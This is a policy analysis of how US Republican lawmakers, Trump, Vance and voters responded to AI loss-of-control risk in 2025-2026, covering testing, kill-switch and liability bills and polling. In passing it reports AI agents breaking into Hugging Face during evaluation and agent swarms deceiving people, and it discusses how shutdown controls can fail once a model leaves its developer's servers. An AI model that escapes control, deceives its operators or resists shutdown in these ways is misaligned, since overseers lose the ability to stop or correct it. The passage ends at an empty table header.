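Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after Hawley's speech on transhumanism. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for the largest AI systems, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure used in Biden's 2023 order. Every developer of such a system would have to take part. If the department asked, the developer would also have to hand over its code, training data and model weights, which are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. These duties would begin as soon as a company took steps to start a training run of that size.

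The department would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents begins with loss of control and also includes weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This item reflects Hawley's older complaints about technology companies, and it is hard to see how anyone could test a model for it before release.

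The bill gives seven descriptions of loss of control, and a system would have to meet only one of them. Some match what researchers fear, such as a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" or pursues goals that its designers did not intend. Others are much looser. One covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators, which would include a customer-service chatbot that gives a user a recipe. Only the last of the seven mentions harm to humanity. The loose wording matters less than it would in a criminal law, because an incident would bring no punishment and the definition mainly determines what data the testers collect.

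Companies that stay out of the programme would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit, and could not release their systems, even as open source. But the bill does not require a system to pass any test. A developer that took part and supplied what the department asked for could lawfully release a model that the testers expected to escape human control. Steve Bannon and other Trump allies went further in May 2026 and called for government approval before release.

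The bill would require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, covering licences for developers and automated monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Few Republican senators would normally sponsor a bill that mentions public ownership of a leading industry, even as one option. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

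Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence is worded much like the one in the ban Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a year later. Both cover AI that can "match or exceed" human performance. Hawley and Blumenthal's also requires that the system be able to work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could "circumvent human control or oversight". A very capable system without that potential would fall outside their definition, so loss of control is part of what they meant by superintelligence.

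In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office opened by saying that the bill's programme would track safety concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections. The opening did not mention that the bill also dealt with machines that resist being shut down.

Few senators cosponsored the bill. In its first weeks it had one Democratic cosponsor and no Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics' record, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Blackburn became the first Republican cosponsor on 19 March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, with cosponsors only from Blumenthal's Connecticut and Blackburn's Tennessee. Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium,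 chairs that committee.

Hawley's bill on children and chatbots drew much more Republican support. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, shows that four other Republican senators supported it by 10 December 2025: Katie Britt of Alabama, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Lee of Utah. Blumenthal also worked with Hawley on this bill, and Hawley was promoting both bills that autumn. The subject probably explains much of the difference, though a senator might also have preferred the GUARD Act because it regulates one kind of product and does not require companies to give the government their model weights.

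### Hawley's push in autumn 2026

Hawley became much more active after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By 11 September he had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). A few days later he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their claim that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." In the letter, they based their case for the bill mainly on AI systems acting on their own, whereas a year earlier Hawley's office had stressed security, liberties and jobs.

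He was careful to present the bill as an administrative improvement to what the White House was already doing, although it would create a compulsory programme with fines of $1 million a day. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up".

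Cruz's committee controlled the bill, so Hawley held a hearing in the subcommittee he chaired, a Homeland Security panel that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The hearing, on 30 September, was about AI agents that hack computer systems. The witnesses included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR and Daniel Kokotajlo. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had declined an invitation, and that OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

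The day before, Hawley had announced a second bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who send out an agent to commit crimes. Hawley told the hearing that AI agents were products, and that if one crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". By the evening of 1 October he had introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

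The liability bill deals with loss of control less directly than the testing bill does. It would give companies a financial reason to keep agents under control, but it would work mainly after the damage was done, and a lawsuit is of little use against irreversible harm. The bill does address a gap in present law, because hacking laws can require proof of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that this standard was written for human criminals. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors may find no person who intended the crime. Ohm recommended strict liability, which is harder on companies than Hawley's recklessness standard because a developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been.

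Hobbhahn's advice bore more directly on stopping a system in time. He wanted Congress to require evaluations while companies are still developing models and using them internally. He also wanted developers to preserve each agent's "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works, so that investigators could trace what it did and why.

The other Republicans who spoke at the hearing gave Hawley little support. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged "fears" about the technology, then said "we must continue to innovate". Ashley Moody of Florida talked about fraud and harm to children, though she also asked the witnesses about incident reporting, which would help officials learn about agents that had escaped control.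 The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, said that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough.

There may also be an electoral motive. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarises a Politico report in which the Republican strategist Jason Roe said politicians who seized on AI would probably reach voters outside their own party. Hawley had sponsored his testing bill a year before AI looked likely to attract such voters. His record is the strongest evidence of a lasting commitment on the subject from any Republican in Congress.

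### Kennedy's emergency button

Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The model's developer, not the government, would control the switch. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that he was thinking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He said this could, in the worst case, put a model beyond effective human control. His case for the bill was almost entirely about loss of control, and he did not mention jobs, children or data centres.

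A kill switch is hard to build for a model that can leave the company's servers. A company can cut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it has much less power over a copy that has moved to someone else's computers, and none over a model whose weights the public has already downloaded. Kennedy also describes the duty as applying to companies that sell a model, so it is unclear whether it would cover one that a company uses only internally or is still testing, as was the case with the agents that breached Hugging Face.

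On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate skip committee work, debate and a recorded vote. Any senator can block it by objecting, because it sets aside the rules that protect each senator's right to debate and amend a bill. If a senator objects, the sponsor can still try the ordinary route, but the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the floor, and most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate.

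Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered instead to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned this down because he thought another study would cause more delay. The next day, Paul said that senators should first hear from people in the industry, and that regulating all of it in a single day on the floor would be "crazy" (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

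Paul's procedural objection was reasonable, since no Senate committee had voted on the bill and a rule for a whole industry needs careful definitions. His example of the doctor is weaker, because Kennedy said he meant advanced models, and a switch built into the underlying model would not require each doctor to build another. Paul's offer of a study committee implies that he takes the risk from superintelligence seriously enough to examine it. In 2025 he had opposed the moratorium, a federal ban on state AI rules. Opposing both that ban and a hasty federal rule is consistent with his general distrust of federal power.

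Paul had conservative support outside the Senate. In the headline of *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that Paul was right to block the bill.

Headlines saying that "the Senate" had blocked the bill were misleading, because one senator blocked it and the other 99 did not have to take a position. Nobody knows how many Republicans would have voted for Kennedy's bill, but he told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said before making the request that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the weeks after them. He thought a kill switch was the only idea with a chance in the near term, and he was unsure whether anyone would object.

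Other senators confirmed that account. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he did not see a solution ready for a vote. Several senators said that their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch on 15 September, although the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff were then in the news. Asked about the chances of legislation, Rick Scott listed the unfinished work on elections and the budget and replied, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Scott ranked other work above AI, but his answer does not show that he dismissed the danger.

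Majority Leader John Thune was preparing a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Cruz was also working on it. They had not released the text by mid-September. Aides told Roll Call that it built on an earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability, but that description is too vague to count the bill as action on loss of control.

### The House: a hearing and a bill

House Republicans began by focusing on competition with China. The Republican majority chose that theme for a hearing of the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2025, called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", while the Senate was still arguing about the moratorium. The most direct question about loss of control came from a Democrat, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, who asked whether a country that lost control of its AI, including the United States, could give rise to an independent superintelligent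 actor that the whole world would have to deal with.

One of the witnesses that day was Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group concerned with advanced AI. A year later he helped promote the first House bill on the subject with a Republican sponsor, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. They were responding to the Hugging Face breach, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), which Lieu's office posted.

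Their bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to contain or shut down their most powerful systems. Unlike Kennedy's, it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a serious incident occurred. This makes it harder for conservatives to accept than Kennedy's bill, because it gives federal officials power over a private company's product. But it would also help when a company has a switch and hesitates, for commercial reasons, to use it, which Kennedy's bill does not cover.

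Tom's Hardware pointed out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The exclusion makes sense when researchers provoke a model to misbehave and the effects stay inside the lab. But OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they attacked Hugging Face, so the government might have been unable to use the new power in the case that prompted the bill.

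Moran presented the bill as compatible with continued AI development, saying "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should". Beall made the same argument in a statement from Ted Lieu's office, comparing control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. He predicted that developers who could shut down their agents would release products sooner and win customers from those who could not. This argument is useful to Republicans because it makes control part of the race with China. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because a developer might discover that its controls did not work only after needing them.

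The sponsors also said that the government had already shut down AI models under a law written for another purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Tom's Hardware noted that the department had not ordered a shutdown. The episode suggests that officials can already stop a commercial service, but only indirectly, and that export law would be a poor tool against a system that its developer could no longer control.

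Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is a less certain example of concern about loss of control. Besides overriding state laws, it would make large developers publish a framework that covers whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Under the bill's text, the probability and size of a model's expected benefits are weighed against those of its catastrophic risks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Because a catastrophe could come from a terrorist with a biological weapon as well as from loss of control, Obernolte has acted on extreme risk in general. Publishing a framework would not by itself enable anyone to switch a system off.

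Other activity in the House had little to do with loss of control. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, was founding a caucus for small AI businesses with the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam. The caucus planned to work on a federal framework. None of these bills could move quickly, because Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which would last until after the election.

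### Blackburn's federal proposal

Marsha Blackburn promised a national framework when she helped defeat the moratorium, and in March 2026 she released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Roll Call (2026) described a text of nearly 300 pages that would replace state regulation, put a "duty of care" on AI developers and end websites' legal protection for what their users post. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It could apply to a developer that ignored signs of an AI system escaping control, but it would apply equally to one whose chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm.

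Her draft combined her own proposals with those of colleagues in both parties. She also cosponsored Hawley's testing bill in the same week, so she had probably decided to make his programme part of her effort. His bill lists loss of control as the first danger, but none of the federal laws she had asked for eight months earlier, in July 2025, concerned it. Her 300-page draft is weaker evidence of her views than the cosponsorship, because she was running for governor of Tennessee and would not have had to see the draft through the Senate if she won.

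### Utah and Florida

Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative and former Google employee, may be the Republican who took the clearest risk over AI legislation. In 2026 he sponsored a transparency bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and separate plans for protecting children. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers. The catastrophic-risk plans are the part relevant to loss of control, but the child-protection plans helped make the bill attractive in a conservative state.

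The White House pressed Fiefia to drop the bill, an early target of its campaign against state AI laws, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The bill did not pass, but Fiefia stayed publicly defiant for months. He then ran for the state Senate, attacking technology companies' political spending, and won his primary in June 2026. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he said afterwards. His victory shows that a Republican could defy the Trump administration on AI and still win a primary, at least in one Utah district. Voters there may have liked his attacks on "tech oligarch" money more than his views on catastrophic risk.

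Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has been at least as willing to oppose Trump on AI, but on other issues. In December 2025 he proposed giving parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, restricting the use of a person's likeness without consent, and preventing utilities from passing the cost of data centres on to residents. He has also condemned the idea that machines should supplant human beings, which resembles the objections to transhumanism in Hawley's 2025 speech. His December proposals would not help people stop an AI system they could no longer control.

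### How many have acted

The table separates what each proposal would do about loss of control from its other subjects, with its position in early October 2026.

| Proposal | Republicans behind it | On loss of control | On other subjects | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blackburn | Compulsory federal testing | Weapons, infrastructure, civil liberties, jobs | No vote |
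| Liability bill | Hawley | Liability when agents cause harm | Criminal use of agents | Newly introduced |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | A kill switch that companies control | None in his account of it | Paul objected |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Moran | Shutdown ability; federal orders to use it | None prominent | No vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | Only as a form of catastrophic risk | Overriding state laws | No vote |
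| Trump America AI Act | Blackburn | Possibly, through a duty of care | Websites' liability, replacing state laws | Draft |
| Utah transparency bill | Fiefia | Plans for catastrophic risk | Plans for protecting children | Failed |
| Florida proposals | DeSantis | None | Children, likenesses, data centres | Varied |

On a strict count, four of about 270 Republicans in Congress have sponsored or cosponsored a bill that deals directly with loss of control. Including Obernolte would make it five. The true number may be higher, because a House member could have cosponsored Moran's bill without attracting attention. By comparison, five Republican senators, including Hawley, backed his GUARD Act within months of its introduction, while only three have sponsored or cosponsored any of the Senate bills on loss of control in the table.

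The number of Republican legislators who have only spoken is harder to establish, because nobody keeps a register of remarks as Congress does of bills. Greene, Cruz and Paul have each acknowledged the danger of very advanced AI without sponsoring a bill to control it, although Paul offered a study. Ernst's mention of "fears" was too general to count. Several more Republicans commented in September, when Trump called the risk a hoax. Legislators who have spoken without acting probably outnumber those who have acted, but by less than the volume of populist broadcasting might suggest, since Bannon, Glenn Beck and Joe Allen hold no office.

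Kennedy and Moran are not leading figures of the populist right, and neither built his case on hostility to Silicon Valley. Both acted within weeks of the first news that AI agents had broken into another company's systems, or of the public warnings that followed. Before the breach, only Hawley among the four had both attacked technology companies for years and sponsored a bill on loss of control. Of the four bills that deal most directly with loss of control, three have a Democratic partner, and a Republican stopped Kennedy's on the floor.

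## How Republican officials answered Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax

Until the autumn of 2026, Republicans who worried about AI escaping human control could say they disagreed with Trump's advisers rather than with Trump. That became harder on 14 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, when he called the danger a hoax. That week, more than a dozen Republican legislators told reporters that they took AI's risks seriously. Far fewer described the danger of AI escaping human control, and others accused the AI companies of exaggerating it for profit.

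### Amodei's essay and Trump's posts

Over the summer, AI agents carried out a series of hacks that showed they could work together to deceive people. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Sam Altman agreed and wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

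In Ireland that Sunday, Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force. On Monday he posted repeatedly on Truth Social, his social network. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

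Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, so he was not arguing that the companies should do as they liked. But a president's power over a company is little help if the company can no longer stop its own AI system, which is what Amodei and Altman were worried about. A safeguard that depends on one president also lasts only until his term ends.

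Some House Republicans immediately followed Trump's lead. Republicans on the Science Committee publicised their investigation into whether foreign interests were behind opposition to data centres, according to *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026). The administration, however, was quietly split over whether to rein in AI, according to *Existential threat divides White House* (Raw Story, 2026).

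### Republicans who said the risk was real

MS NOW, the cable news channel formerly called MSNBC, asked Republican lawmakers about the president's position. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises their answers. More than a dozen said they took the risks seriously. MS NOW found that Republicans were struggling to say what their party's position should be, but most acknowledged that it should not be Trump's.

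Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina gave the bluntest reply. "It's not a hoax," he said, and he advised anyone telling Trump otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Tillis was not a habitual critic of the industry, and in July 2025 he had been the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium on state AI laws. He could also contradict Trump without risking a primary defeat, because he was not running again. Trump had threatened to back a primary challenger against him during the fight over the 2025 tax bill, as CNN (2025) reported, and Tillis had then announced his retirement.

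Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana gave the most specific description of loss of control. He spoke of "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like "an independent species" and "no longer work for us". Two days after Trump's posts, he asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill.

The other answers are harder to interpret. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", a judgement about voters that he could make even if he believed AI was perfectly safe. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Either man could have been thinking of cyberattacks or lost jobs rather than loss of control. Norman had announced in 2025 that he would run for governor, which meant giving up his House seat.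 Van Drew's answer is more surprising, because he had pledged Trump his "undying support" when he left the Democratic Party in 2019, and his seat was up for election in November.

John Thune's opinion mattered most because he was the majority leader. When reporters asked him whether AI was an existential threat, he said that it carried "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me", but he added that some people always talk about the worst case. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that the bill he was preparing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would make developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. It also reported that Republicans did not dispute Trump's right to lead on AI policy but said that Congress had a part in it.

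Others wanted rules but said little about the danger. Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana said it was reasonable to expect "some guardrails" but warned that China would win if America slowed down, according to Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026).

Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had gone further than any of them and called for the country to "slow down development of AI" so the government could catch up, a position closer to Amodei's than to Trump's. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, told voters that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. Rogers had not publicly replied when ABC News published *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) on 18 September. In Texas, the Republican candidate Ken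 Paxton was campaigning on his lawsuits against social media companies and on limits on chatbots for minors, but had not commented on the safety warnings.

### Johnson's narrower hoax

Speaker Mike Johnson took three positions in three days. On Sunday night, before Trump's hoax posts, he wrote that "we all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails". On Monday he said Congress "may need to do something", but that guardrails already existed and that "corporate responsibility" was a big part of the answer. On Tuesday he defended Trump, saying "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up" and noting that the election was 49 days away. He said Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years".

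Trump had dismissed AI takeover and "all other things bad", while Johnson defended only the narrower claim that it was not certain everyone would die. Hardly anyone had said it was certain. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said AI "could" kill people by the end of the decade, and Amodei's prediction about the internet was also about what might happen. Johnson's version was politically useful because it let a Republican side with the president and still favour some rules.

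Johnson admitted that Congress was "not the expert on this subject", and had earlier said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards. Instead, the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centres and went into recess until after the election.

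### Vance and Frankenstein

Vice President JD Vance had sounded uneasy about AI before Trump posted that its risks were a hoax. In an interview reported on 2 September, he told a Christian podcaster that there was "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, and mentioned a burial ceremony held for a retired model. Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, noted that his tone differed from that of the administration's case for deregulation. But Vance's objection was religious, and would apply even to an AI that followed its instructions exactly.

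On 14 September Vance said that Americans should not "be scared of anything", and that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". But he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that would deal with the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

He explained his view further on *All-In*, a technology podcast that David Sacks helped start. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him complaining that people at the frontier of AI say they have built Frankenstein and then propose "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defences and share them. He said companies were desperate for tools to protect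 themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models but could not get them.

In Paris in 2025, Vance had compared AI to Lafayette's sword. The Frankenstein image is very different because the creature escapes its maker. Taken literally, "stop" is a stronger demand than Amodei's request to slow down, but Vance appealed to the companies' consciences and proposed nothing to enforce it. If one company stopped alone, its competitors would keep building, which is why Altman had asked for the government's help with "international coordination". Vance ridiculed world governance, which left that problem unsolved.

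Vance was more generous about motives than his Trojan horse remark suggested, saying that everyone he knew considered Amodei "very earnest" and that the essay was "not about regulatory capture". By the end of the month he had dismissed the idea that AI could become a force like Skynet, seizing nuclear weapons and unleashing killer robots, but warned that advanced models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026)). He therefore rejected the extreme form of loss of control but accepted a danger that can involve either human hackers or AI agents acting on their own.

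Journalists disagreed about whether Vance sided with Trump or with those worried about AI. Stan listed him among Trump's backers. *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026), from the Christian broadcaster CBN News, placed him among the worried, and its full headline describes him as warning of "Frankenstein". The Salon writer Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, thought his "half-skeptical act" was a model for Republicans who wanted to move beyond Trumpism. As a vice president considering a run in 2028, Vance had reason to leave both interpretations open.

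### Senators who saw a bid for profit

A week after the posts, several Republican senators told Raw Story that the companies were trying to profit from fear. In *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz said he saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies" and that they wanted the government to shut out new competitors. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, people who asked him for regulation always meant they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". He opposed a slowdown because China would not slow down, but he wanted engineers to concentrate on safety.

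Cruz and Trump both distrusted industry leaders' calls for regulation, but for conflicting reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Cruz thought the rules would make them richer. Neither man mentioned that the same law might ruin some companies and enrich others. The charge of rent-seeking also doesn't address the hacks, which happened regardless of what the companies stood to gain by describing them.

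Despite his suspicion, Cruz was helping Thune with the bill on catastrophic risks. Kennedy was both distrustful and alarmed. In Grabien's clip *Sen. John Kennedy*, he called AI's developers "high-IQ stupid people" whom "you wouldn't want" dating your sister. Josh Hawley also saw the companies' untrustworthiness as a reason for government testing. Tillis, by contrast, took the danger seriously because he believed what the companies reported.

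The table separates belief in loss of control from support for rules and distrust of companies, going by what each official said in public.

| Official | Loss of control is real | AI needs some rules | AI companies are not to be trusted | Next election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Yes | Yes, a kill switch | Yes, he mocks their judgement | 2028 |
| Hawley | Yes | Yes, compulsory testing | Yes | 2030 |
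| Tillis | Yes, on the companies' evidence | Not stated | No | Retiring |
| Thune | Possibly | Yes, with a "light touch" | Not stated | 2028 |
| Cramer | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | 2030 |
| Norman | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | Leaving the House |
| Van Drew | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | November 2026 |
| Sheehy | Unclear | Yes, without a slowdown | Not stated | 2030 |
| Johnson | No | Yes, if they are light | No, he relies on their responsibility | November 2026 |
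| Vance | Not in its extreme form | Yes, if Congress and Trump agree | Partly | Perhaps 2028 |
| Cruz | Doubts the warnings | Yes, he is working on a bill | Yes | 2030 |
| Scott | Doubts the warnings | Not stated | Yes | 2030 |
| Budd | Unclear | Wants companies to focus on safety | Yes | 2028 |

Only the first three clearly contradicted Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax. A larger group accepted some kind of rule, including Johnson, who also defended the word "hoax".

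### Bannon and the populist media

Steve Bannon did not adopt Trump's position. The day after Trump's posts, he appeared with Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly, where he attacked "oligarchs" and the Chinese Communist Party but not the president. This let him keep his own position on AI without asking his audience to choose between him and Trump.

Populist writers disagreed that month, much as the senators did, about whether to believe people who build AI when they say it is dangerous. Luke Nicastro relied on their warnings, while the blogger Sundance dismissed the warnings as self-interested and supported the president.

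### What the answers cost

The results depended partly on which Republicans reporters chose to ask. Raw Story published its summary of MS NOW's report on 18 September, under a headline about a broad break with Trump. Five days later it reported that Republicans were scoffing at the warnings. Both articles can be accurate, since there were about 270 Republicans in Congress and each article covered only a few. The "more than a dozen" legislators in MS NOW's report were roughly one in twenty, and readers can't estimate how much of the party shared their view without knowing how many legislators MS NOW approached and how many refused to answer. Raw Story and MS NOW also have liberal audiences that enjoy reading about Republican divisions.

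The question made it easy to disagree with Trump, because a legislator can say that AI risk is "not a hoax" without promising anything, and may be thinking of hackers or scams rather than loss of control. Johnson's reply shows that the two camps differed little in practice, since he also favoured guardrails in principle.

The timing also reduced the political risk of contradicting Trump. None of the nine senators in the table was on the ballot that November. Nearly every state had already held its primaries, so Trump could not back a primary challenger against a disloyal House member until 2028. But safe seats do not explain why the senators disagreed with one another, since Cruz and Scott were as secure as Hawley and Cramer. The dissenters probably meant what they said, but their remarks that week are weak evidence of what they would give up to act on those views.

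Republicans who faced voters in November were more willing to act against Trump's wishes on data centres. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026) describes how Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong Trump supporter in a tight race, reversed himself and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits. Rogers wanted a one-year halt to data-centre construction in Michigan. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make the centres pay for the utilities they use. None of these positions concerned loss of control of AI, but they carried some risk because Trump had written in August that communities opposed to data centres "want to be backwards and poor".

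### From October to December

The posts of 14 September did not silence Hawley, who continued with his hearing on rogue agents and his liability bill after the attention faded. On 2 October Raw Story, summarising Politico, described him as one of Trump's "staunch allies" and said his "populist push" was exposing a schism. But his disagreement with the White House predated the posts, as he had been pushing for federal testing since 2025.

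The party's defeat in November gave Republicans another reason to reconsider their positions. PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reports that on 1 December Vance told students at a Christian college in Alabama that he had been "navel gazing" for weeks, and urged his party to address economic insecurity. He had expressed a similar concern about lost jobs to technology investors in March 2025. Tillis and Representative Chip Roy of Texas, another Republican who had urged caution about AI, will leave Congress in January. Kennedy and Hawley will remain in the Senate, but in the minority, where their bills will need Democratic support to reach the floor.

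## What surveys show about Republican and Democratic voters

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted AI to stay under human control. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in the early 2020s, but by autumn 2026 they were less worried on most of the questions for which pollsters reported results by party. Voters in both parties were more likely to see a high risk of hacking or job losses than of human extinction.

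### Questions about control

The most direct questions come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies advanced AI. The institute recruited them from online panels of people who sign up to take surveys. It found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. It also found that 84% and 83%, respectively, agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The institute called the partisan differences "negligible". The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so a gap of five points could easily be chance.

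The wording of these questions made agreement easy. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any statement, and the only answers offered were "agree", "disagree" and "not sure". One question, printed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), combined the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with the proposal that Congress should ensure that somebody deals with it. A voter who doubted the claim but supported the proposal had no way to say so. The question about the off switch did not mention any drawbacks, such as a slower release or a lead for China.

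The institute got different results when it made voters choose between policies. One option would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Another would set mandatory safety and security standards, and a third would leave developers unregulated.

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
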